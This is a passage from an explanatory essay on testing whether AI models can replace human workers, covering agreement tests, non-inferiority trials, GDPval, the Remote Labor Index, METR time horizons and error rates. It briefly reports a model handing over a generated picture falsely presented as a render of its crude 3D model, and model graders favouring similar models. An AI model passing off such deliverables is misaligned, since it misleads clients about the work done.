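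A model that passes such a test is a good enough substitute, but it needn't behave like a person. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter requirement, that swapping in the model should neither lower nor raise agreement noticeably. The model it tested met this requirement for film ratings but not for fact-checking. The requirement makes sense for simulating a varied group of people, but it is a drawback when choosing a replacement for them, because a model could fail by being more consistent than they are.

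### Where the group is wrong

All these tests reward a model for giving answers close to the group's. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when people choose between categories, the best possible model under their test always gives the majority's answer. A model therefore loses points when it is right and the majority is wrong.

Wittman's 1941 scale shows how much the choice of standard can matter. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff did so for 52%. For at least 38% of these patients, then, the scale was right and the staff were wrong. A tester who used the staff's opinion as the standard would have counted those correct predictions as errors.

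There is some evidence that models whose answers are closer to the group's are also more accurate. Omar and colleagues had one dataset with known answers, in which people sorted small photographs into categories such as animals and vehicles. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is reassuring for similar tasks, but the average person was right 94% of the time on this one. The result is only weak evidence about grant applications, where reviewers might make the same mistakes as each other far more often.

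The tests can also hide disagreement between groups of people. On a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of raters. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, three of the four failed against Latino raters, whom the larger groups had outvoted in the pooled test.

Forcing people to choose one answer can also lead to picking a worse model. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues studied tasks in which many cases have more than one correct rating (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, 2025). Models chosen by the usual methods performed up to 34% worse than models chosen by a method that allowed for several correct answers.

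### Non-inferiority trials

If the right answer eventually becomes known, a tester can count errors and doesn't need the group's opinion. Medicine has a standard design for this, the non-inferiority trial, which researchers use to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the established one. They decide beforehand how much worse is acceptable and call this the margin, δ. The new treatment passes only if the data rule out a shortfall of δ or more.

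Under the cost rule, the trial has to show that e − h < δ, where the margin δ is (c − m)/L. For the insurer, the margin is 5 percentage points for luggage claims and 0.1 for fire claims.

Suppose the insurer randomly assigns 1,000 claims to handlers and 1,000 to the model, and later audits find 50 wrong decisions by the handlers and 56 by the model. The model's error rate is 0.6 points higher, but allowing for chance at the usual 5% level, the true difference could be as high as about 2.2 points. That is below the margin for luggage claims, so the model passes for those, but it is well above the margin for fire claims, so the same result would not justify handing those over. If the handlers and the model both had a true error rate of 5%, the insurer would need about 240 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority for luggage, and nearly 600,000 for fires.

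Testers often report only a weaker finding, that the difference was "not statistically significant". A small enough study will nearly always produce this result, however bad the model is. For example, Ahmed and colleagues had a model do half of one person's work on a task, choosing the cases where it was most confident, and found no significant change in agreement. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a change large enough to matter.

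Random assignment is necessary when the decision affects the outcome. Testing is simpler with scans that are later checked by biopsy, because the model and the doctor can read the same scan without changing the biopsy result. Grant decisions are the hardest to test. A foundation could fund a few rejected applications at random to see how they turn out, but it would be spending money on projects it expects to do worse.

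Reiter argues in *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?* that nothing can substitute for measuring a system's effects in real use. His group ran a randomised trial of a computer system meant to help people stop smoking and found that it didn't work, which ratings of how its text read could not have established.

### What spoils a test

A model may have seen the test cases and their answers in its training data, which is called contamination. It can then repeat answers it would not have reached itself, and its score is a poor measure of how well it would do on new cases. Calderon and colleagues warn that two of their datasets, SummEval and MT-Bench, were public and popular enough that the models may have seen them. Those were also the only two datasets on which no model passed when given instructions but no examples, so any contamination was not enough to produce a pass. The safest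 test cases are unpublished ones, such as an organisation's own files, or ones that people wrote and answered after the model's training ended.

The prompt also affects the results. On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini won none of its comparisons until Calderon and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt, after which it won 77% on average. Asking models to reason step by step made results worse in 45% of cases. In Omar and colleagues' tests, the pass rate rose from 35% to 47% when each model could use its best prompt for each dataset.

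Part of such a rise may be luck. If a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing with any one prompt, and the chances are independent, trying 20 prompts gives it a 64% chance of passing at least once. Results from the same model are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models on 631 German students' answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of the 103 grading criteria, at least one combination passed the Alternative Annotator Test. That shows promise, but a university can't know in advance which combination will pass on next year's exam. It should choose a prompt using one set of answers, test it on another, then use it unchanged.

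The cases in the test should resemble the cases in the job, including those on which experts disagree. Testers are often tempted to drop these because the rest have a cleaner answer key, but the rest are also easier. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each of a chatbot's replies, and all five agreed on only about a quarter. On that quarter, a model making a yes-or-no judgement matched them 93% of the time, and its agreement was lower where people disagreed more. Reporting only the 93% would therefore overstate how well the model matched people across all the replies.

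Weak human baselines make a model look better than it is. Baumartz and colleagues cite a study by Gilardi and colleagues in which an early version of ChatGPT did better than crowdworkers but worse than trained annotators, so the result depended on whom the tester hired. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose poor annotators to help a model pass, and ask testers to report how well the annotators agreed with each other. In Omar and colleagues' version of the test, even a model that answers at random can pass when agreement between people is below 0.1, and they recommend not running the test when it is below 0.2.

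Reiter, writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, thought that models could replace most ratings by crowdworkers and students but not careful error-marking by specialists. He cited legal experts who found many problems in model-written texts, and doubted that a model would have noticed them. Newer models may well notice more, but comparing them with crowdworkers cannot show whether they do.

### The dispute over search results

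Search engine researchers have debated whether models should replace human judges entirely. They compare search systems by how many relevant documents each one finds, and have traditionally paid people, called assessors, to decide which documents are relevant. A model can judge far more documents for the same money. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, argues against leaving the judging entirely to models, though it acknowledges that one study found good agreement between models and assessors, both on single documents and on the resulting ranking of search systems.

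The column's objections concern problems that good average agreement can hide. For example, a model may favour search systems built on the same or a similar model. Suppose assessors would give three systems 60, 55 and 52 points. The ranking stays correct if the model gives every system 10 extra points, but the worst system comes first if only the third gets them because it shares an underlying model with the one doing the scoring. A model might also mark a page claiming that lemons cure cancer as relevant to someone who asks whether they do, because the page is on topic, even though it is false and harmful.

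The column also points to a circularity. If a model is the best available judge of answers, a developer could use it to write the answers. A system trained on the model's judgements may never become better than the model. If the model is also used for testing, it may mark a better system's answers as wrong where they differ from its own.

The column says that no technical solution can overcome these problems. That seems too strong for favouritism, which testers can look for by having human assessors re-judge a sample of each system's results. False pages are difficult for human assessors too, according to the column. The circularity is harder to deal with, because testers need a standard other than the judge to detect a system that is better than the judge. The column says it isn't clear how anyone would recognise a model whose relevance judgements were better than people's.

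The column recommends more research on two arrangements between full automation and people working alone. In one, the model helps the assessor, for instance by summarising a document or highlighting passages. In the other, the model judges and a person checks, perhaps only when two models disagree. The second saves more work, but people tend to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Even when people are in charge, the judgements may not be their own. The column cites evidence that a large proportion of crowdworkers already use language models to do their work, so a tester who hires them as the human standard may partly be comparing one model with another.

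## Results on real professional work

Since 2025, three large studies have had people judge models' work on realistic professional tasks, and their results differ widely. Brand and Burnham report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the best score in February 2026 was 74% on OpenAI's GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The third study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives an average of 60%. All three numbers can be correct, because the studies gave models different work and asked the graders different questions.

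### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. It picked 44 occupations done largely on a computer, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quote in Excel from a price list and find the standards for it online. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm uses two field investigators' reports and some images to write a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take professionals 7 hours on average, according to *GDPval* (2025), and some come with dozens of files.

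Professionals from the same occupation grade the work by comparing a person's version with a model's, without knowing which is which. They rate one as better or call it a tie, considering structure, style, formatting and relevance as well as correctness. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the 220 public tasks, with wins or ties on 47.6% (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*), so graders still preferred the professional's work slightly more than half the time.

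GPT-5.2 Pro scored the 74% from February 2026 by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. It lost the other 26%. The natural standard for such a score is 57%, which is what two equally good professionals would each score if graders called 14% of their comparisons ties. Each would win 43% and lose 43%. On these tasks, graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's more than twice as often as the reverse.

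That is a strong result, but some of it may come from how the work looked. Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of only 14% on tasks with plain-text answers, against 45% for Excel files, 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Gizmodo notes that the model was especially good at formatting and slide layout. Plain-text tasks may be harder for other reasons, so the figures don't prove that graders favored better-looking work. But Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI has published little about how it gets graders to think like a paying customer.

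They found a smaller problem in the tasks that require web research, which are more than half of the total. About 5% of the tasks are written from the standpoint of a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come. A model tested after that period can look up what the professional had to predict.

### The Remote Labor Index

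The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from jobs that clients had paid for. Experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, supplied its 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Half cost $200 or less, and the average was about $600.

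Many of the projects involve design, video, audio or 3D models. One client wanted a model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

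Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, knowing which is which. A project passes if most of them judge that the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

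When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects, or 6 of the 240. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs now list it at 15.8%, about 38 projects. With so few projects, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%.

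Better models account for only part of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, early agents had an hour for each project, and their computers lacked much of the relevant software. By July 2026 the testers allowed 24 hours and supplied more than 30 professional applications. They also added a second agent, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes as criticising the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Claude Opus 4.5 had the extra time and software and still scored only about 4%, so those alone were not enough. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 worked under nearly the same conditions, so most of the difference between their scores probably comes from the models. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, $150 per project against $50 for Opus 4.8, mainly because it costs more for the same amount of text.

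A much higher score followed in November 2026. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. He takes these figures from comparisons published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Hinchcliffe doesn't say who graded the projects or how much time and money the agents had. Those details matter because the jump is so large. Until independent evaluators confirm the result, 41.3% is best treated as a developer's claim about its own product. Even if it is right, the best agent still fails on most of the projects.

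When the index launched, failures were often easy to see. Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete work such as missing files or truncated videos in 35.7%, and corrupt or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%, with some projects failing in more than one way. Newer models' failures can be harder to spot. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen three-dimensional model of a redesigned bathroom. It also delivered an attractive picture that should have shown that model but came from an image generator, so a client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work.

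### The MIT study

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered far more kinds of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, but put much less effort into each task. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and wrote up to two concrete examples for each of 6,648 tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the job confirmed that the examples were realistic, then gave more than 60,000 ratings of the answers.

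The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see it. A score of 1 to 3 means that someone would have to redo most or all of the work, and 4 to 6 means that it is useful after editing. From 7 upwards, the manager could use the answer as it is. These are the three pass marks and the share of answers that reached each:

| Pass mark | Meaning | Share of answers |
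| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or higher | Meets the minimum requirements without edits | 60% |
| 8 or higher | At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

The 60% is an average over all 41 models, including small and old ones. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The study doesn't cover 2026 models, which probably do better.

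Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair tasks had the highest, 69%. The study covers only tasks with a substantial amount of text, so these rates don't show how well models would do in each field as a whole. For a repairer, the tasks might include writing up a fault but not fixing it.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure. With the human working time in minutes, it is:

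log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

The estimated success rate is about 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. In roughly half of the job families, such as management or legal work, there was no statistically significant link between task length and success. Tests on software tasks have shown a much steeper fall in success as tasks get longer.

The sample favours models. Before collecting ratings, Mertens and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how much time a language model could save on each task, and they dropped tasks with an estimated saving below 10%. This removed purely physical work, but also desk work for which GPT-4 estimated little saving. If those estimates were reasonably accurate, the study left out many of the tasks on which models do worst. The 60% is therefore a success rate on tasks where models were already expected to save time, not the share of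 all work that models can do.

The headline percentages also cover only models, with no human baseline. Managers often send back people's work too. If they would accept 95% of workers' answers without edits, then 60% is poor for a model, but if they would accept 65%, the models are nearly level with workers. A score of 8 means that the rater thought the answer comparable to an average worker's, which depends on each rater's idea of an average worker. GDPval graders have a real professional's work to compare.

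### Automatic scores and human verdicts

All three studies used human graders, which is slow and expensive. Many other benchmarks score answers automatically, and those scores can be much more favorable than a human reviewer's judgement of the same work.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, compared automatic tests with human review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but reviewers found none of it ready to add to the projects without changes. The tests check whether code produces the right output, while the reviewers also wanted documentation, tests for the new code, and code that other programmers could maintain.

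That was a small study of a model that is now old. In a larger one in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR asked people who maintain such projects to review code from newer agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that had passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected code may have needed only small changes, because the agents could not respond to the reviewers' comments as human programmers normally can.

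Using a model as the grader doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that opens both deliverables in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The center adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four older agents roughly matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. But the judge then passed far more of the newer models' projects than the human evaluators did, 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

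According to the Center for AI Safety, judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open the three-dimensional model of the bathroom to discover that the picture is a fake, and one that struggles with the software may never do so. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GDPval, where its automatic grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

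GDPval-AA is a separate ranking that people easily confuse with GDPval. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gives models the public GDPval tasks and has another model, Gemini 3 Pro, choose between their answers. It then turns the choices into Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players. The comparison includes no work by professionals, so a high rating shows only that Gemini 3 Pro tended to choose a model's answers over those of other models. The ratings could be the same whether all the models were better than professionals or all were worse.

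### Why the results differ

Two of the studies tested GPT-5.2 within a few months of each other. The model won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons at its highest effort setting and passed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. The effort setting can hardly explain a gap that large, so most of it must come from differences between the studies.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Mertens and colleagues |
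| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Mostly research and writing | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D | Text, from most occupations |
| Human time | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Mostly 1 to 10 hours |
| Compared with | A professional's work, blind | A freelancer's work, not blind | The rater's idea of a manager's standard |
| Pass mark | Win or tie | At least as good, and acceptable to a client | Usable without edits |

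The pass mark partly explains why the MIT figures are high. Suppose a model writes a competent market report and a professional writes a better one. An MIT rater could give the model's report a 7 or 8, which counts as a success. A GDPval grader would prefer the professional's report, and a Remote Labor Index evaluator would fail the model's. But the pass mark can't explain most of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because both compare the model's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success.

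Brand and Burnham give the greater length of the freelance projects as one reason for the low scores, but later evidence suggests that it is a minor one. By the MIT study's estimate for models released in 2025, a model that succeeds on 70% of 90-minute tasks would still succeed on about 62% of 29-hour tasks. That estimate extrapolates from text tasks to a different kind of work, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on its own projects were flat or rose slightly as the human working time increased. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at things a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music.

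The type of file is a better explanation. A GDPval task usually ends in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code. A freelance project may need a video in time with a voice-over, or views of a building that are consistent from every angle. For this the agent has to operate graphical software and notice what looks wrong, and models have been much weaker at this than at text. The Remote Labor Index also has an unusually large share of multimedia work, because its developers selected projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening. This selection favours work that models are weak at, which is the opposite of the effect of the MIT study's screening.

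Incomplete instructions explain little of the difference, because GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the model everything it needs at the start. That is fairly realistic for freelance work, where a stranger sends a brief and some files, but much less so for office work, where an employee has to find the right version of a file, ask what the boss meant and remember what the company promised a client last year. Both benchmarks therefore probably overstate how well the models would do if someone forwarded them an employee's email.

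APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, provides some evidence for this. Its developer, Mercor, puts the necessary files in a folder with duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. The tasks take experts only about 2 hours, but the best model in February 2026 scored 30%. The clutter is probably not the only cause of the low score. Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, and a model graded the answers against a list of required facts.

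### Applying the results to another task

None of these percentages can serve as the error rate in the cost rule. Raters in the MIT study may fail an answer that only needs a better opening paragraph, or miss a mistake in an answer they pass. GPT-5.2 Pro may lose a GDPval comparison because its quote for medical equipment has the wrong price, or only because the layout is ugly. If a model writes better claim reports than most supervisors, it is worth testing on an insurer's own files, but the insurer still has to count the wrong decisions.

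The MIT figures are most useful to someone who can quickly tell whether an answer is usable. Suppose a text task takes an employee 90 minutes, and a model's answer is usable 70% of the time. If the employee spends 15 minutes checking each answer and redoes the task when the answer isn't usable, the average time is 15 + 0.3 × 90, or 42 minutes. If checking takes an hour, the average is 87 minutes, so the model saves only 3 minutes. An estimate for legal work should use a lower success rate and probably a longer checking time.

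Clients can use the automation rate more directly for freelance projects, because it measures the share of whole projects that a client would accept. Suppose a freelancer would charge $600, and the client first pays $150 for an agent to try, the most that Fable 5 could spend on a project. If the agent fails, the client hires the freelancer as well. With a 15.8% chance of success, the expected cost is 150 + 0.842 × 600, or $655, so hiring the freelancer immediately is cheaper. With the 41.3% reported for Fable 5.2, and assuming the same price, the expected cost falls to $502. Trying the agent first then saves money if checking its work costs less than $98.

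Success rates differ widely between types of project. Early successes were concentrated in sound effects, separating voices from music, logos, report writing and data collection. A client's odds are therefore better than average for a logo and probably worse for an architectural model.

These studies are least useful to the foundation officer. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that takes a long time to evaluate, and the graders in the other two judged only the submitted work. A model's memo recommending the vaccine project could beat another officer's memo in a blind comparison even if the malaria test was the better grant.

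## Rare errors and long tasks

Suppose one kind of error, such as paying a fraudulent claim for a burnt-out factory, costs the insurer $5 million, and its handlers almost never make that error. If a model saves $50 a claim, then under the cost rule it can make the error at most once in 100,000 claims. A model that makes it once in 1,000 claims and is otherwise perfect is 99.9% accurate, but its error rate is 100 times too high.

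### How many clean cases it takes

Errors this rare are hard to measure. If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean cases is only about 5%, so a tester who sees 300 clean cases can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. More generally, after n cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. If experts charge $30 to review each decision, as in the earlier example, the bill rises quickly:

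| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Cost of review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | $9,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $90,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | $9 million |

If the model makes a single error in n cases, the upper bound on its error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need some 475 cases instead of 300 to rule out a rate of 1%. Running the model 300 times on one claim doesn't count as 300 cases. When the developer releases a new version, the tester can't assume that the old record still applies.

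Most benchmarks are far too small to measure how often rare errors occur. GDPval has 220 public tasks, and a perfect score on them would only rule out a failure rate above about 1.4%.

### Time horizons

Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. METR measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, which it calls a time horizon, and defines length as the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals and agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR then fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer for people. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people take, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete.

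An insurer would care more about a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), could not confidently measure even a 95% horizon.

### Ord's constant-failure-rate model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple rule for the failure rate that, if correct, would let people calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% one. Suppose a task consists of equal steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes a 69-step task 50% of the time, a 22-step task 80% of the time and a one-step task 99% of the time. The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (22/69), and the 99% horizon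 is about 0.015 times the 50% horizon (1/69).

The number of steps doesn't matter as long as the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human working time. If T is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is:

success rate = ½^(t/T)

In this model, an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by T, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work has a 25% chance of getting through two days' work. Ord thought a good fit to this model would suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their own mistakes.

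The table compares the formula with METR's estimates. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on that model, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, by Ord's formula | 80% horizon, METR's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
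| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The formula is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and too optimistic for the other three models. At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.5 could do much longer tasks than GPT-5, but at 80% the tasks it could do were hardly longer. The rows are not strictly comparable because the first three use an older set of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set, its estimate of the 50% horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Opus 4.5.

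Mythos Preview has only a lower bound because METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a 50% horizon, testers need many tasks that the model fails. If it succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends heavily on how the fitted curve continues beyond them. The true gap between its two horizons could therefore be wider than the table shows.

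On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A long time horizon on automatically scored software tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can do judgement tasks of the same length.

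### Why the formula doesn't fit

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the formula:

success rate = ½^((t/T)^k)

With k = 1 this is Ord's original model. With k below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks. The table shows what this implies for success rates:

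| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (models) | k = 0.37 (people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than Ord first thought, but models fail more often on short ones, so tasks must be even shorter for models to complete them with high reliability. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon instead of 32%, which is closer to METR's estimates for the newer models. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon drops from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds.

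The 50-second figure is also unreliable. Hamilton found that METR's own type of curve fits slightly better, and Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". He is also puzzled that Opus 4.5 has a typical k despite the huge gap between its two horizons, and suspects noise in the data.

The tasks may explain part of the gap. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30. If so, a model's success rate barely changes over that range, so a small difference in success could move its 80% horizon a long way. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are both in that range.

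*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a k below 1 in METR's curves doesn't establish that agents become more dependable as a task goes on, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. Its average success rate is 41% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks, where Ord's formula would predict 17%. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the tasks with the ten-hour horizon, although the agent never becomes more dependable during a task.

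Zhao looked for better evidence in METR's repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant during each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the risk fell as the task went on, the single task with the same chance of success would be longer than two hours. Zhao estimates that it is only about 1.3 to 1.4 hours long for the median leading model, which gives no sign of a falling risk and may even suggest a rising one, as when early mistakes cause later ones. But this interpretation assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one, and the evidence is weaker for the tasks on which METR timed people.

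A short task isn't safe just because it is short, since the type of work can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By Ord's formula, doubling the length should have cut success to about 21%. Success ranged across types of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models. Mertens and colleagues also found that length had only a weak effect.

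OpenAI's figures are much lower than a 50% horizon of 16 hours would suggest. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer and greatly overstate how well agents handle messy real work. The models and tasks differ, so the gap doesn't show exactly how large the overstatement is, but it is a good reason not to read METR's horizon as the length of job an agent can do in an office.

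### Running the same task again

A model with an 80% success rate might always succeed on four fifths of the tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If it tries every task five times, it would succeed all five times on 80% of the tasks in the first case, but on only about 33% in the second. Testers therefore often report how many tasks a model gets right on all of several attempts.

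One such figure comes from AA-AnalystAgent, a test by Artificial Analysis with questions about real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, but it got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once, and a user who asks only once can't tell which ones.

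Models' results on METR's tasks fall between the two extremes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, across models, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time.

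Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's estimate that the 50% horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter if an agent has to succeed four times out of four. In Ord's model it would be four times shorter, so real agents are more consistent than that model implies. That helps on tasks they can do, but it also means that retrying often won't work on the ones they can't.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, following safety-critical engineering. Robustness means coping with changed conditions, such as a claim form with a new layout. Predictability means recognising when an answer is likely to be wrong, and safety concerns how bad the failures are. The paper argues that making a model more capable doesn't automatically improve any of the four, so testers have to measure them separately.

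Knowing where a model's errors are likely to fall could be especially valuable to the insurer. Suppose a model gets 1% of claims wrong, and 90% of its errors are among the 10% of claims it marks as doubtful. If handlers take the doubtful claims, the error rate on the rest is only about 0.11%. The insurer would first have to verify that the marked claims contain most of the errors.

### Errors that every copy shares

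An insurer that gives its claims to a model replaces a hundred handlers with many copies of the same model. Suppose each handler gets a random 1% of claims wrong, while the model misreads one policy clause and so wrongly refuses every claim for a burst pipe in an empty house, but makes no other errors. If those claims are 1% of the total, the handlers and the model are both 99% accurate.

If a family appeals a wrong refusal, a second handler will probably correct it, but a second copy of the model will refuse the claim again. If a hard winter raises burst pipes in empty houses to 20% of claims, the model's error rate rises to 20% while the handlers' stays at 1%. If every copy of the model wrongly approves some kind of bad claim, a fraudster who discovers this can exploit it repeatedly.

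An average score doesn't show whether the errors have something in common, so the tester has to read them. Even then, reading them won't reveal errors on a rare kind of claim if the sample contains no claims of that kind. If one claim in 1,000 is of that kind, a random sample of 300 claims has a 74% chance of containing none.

Real people and models are less extreme than this example. Handlers who learned from the same manual share some of its mistakes, and a model can change its answer from one run to the next. METR's repeated runs suggest that copies of a model do tend to fail on the same tasks, but those runs used software tasks and don't show how often this happens with insurance claims. One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction may fix every copy, while the insurer would have to retrain each of a hundred handlers. But the insurer has to find the error first, and an update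 that fixes one shared error can introduce another.

### People make serious errors too

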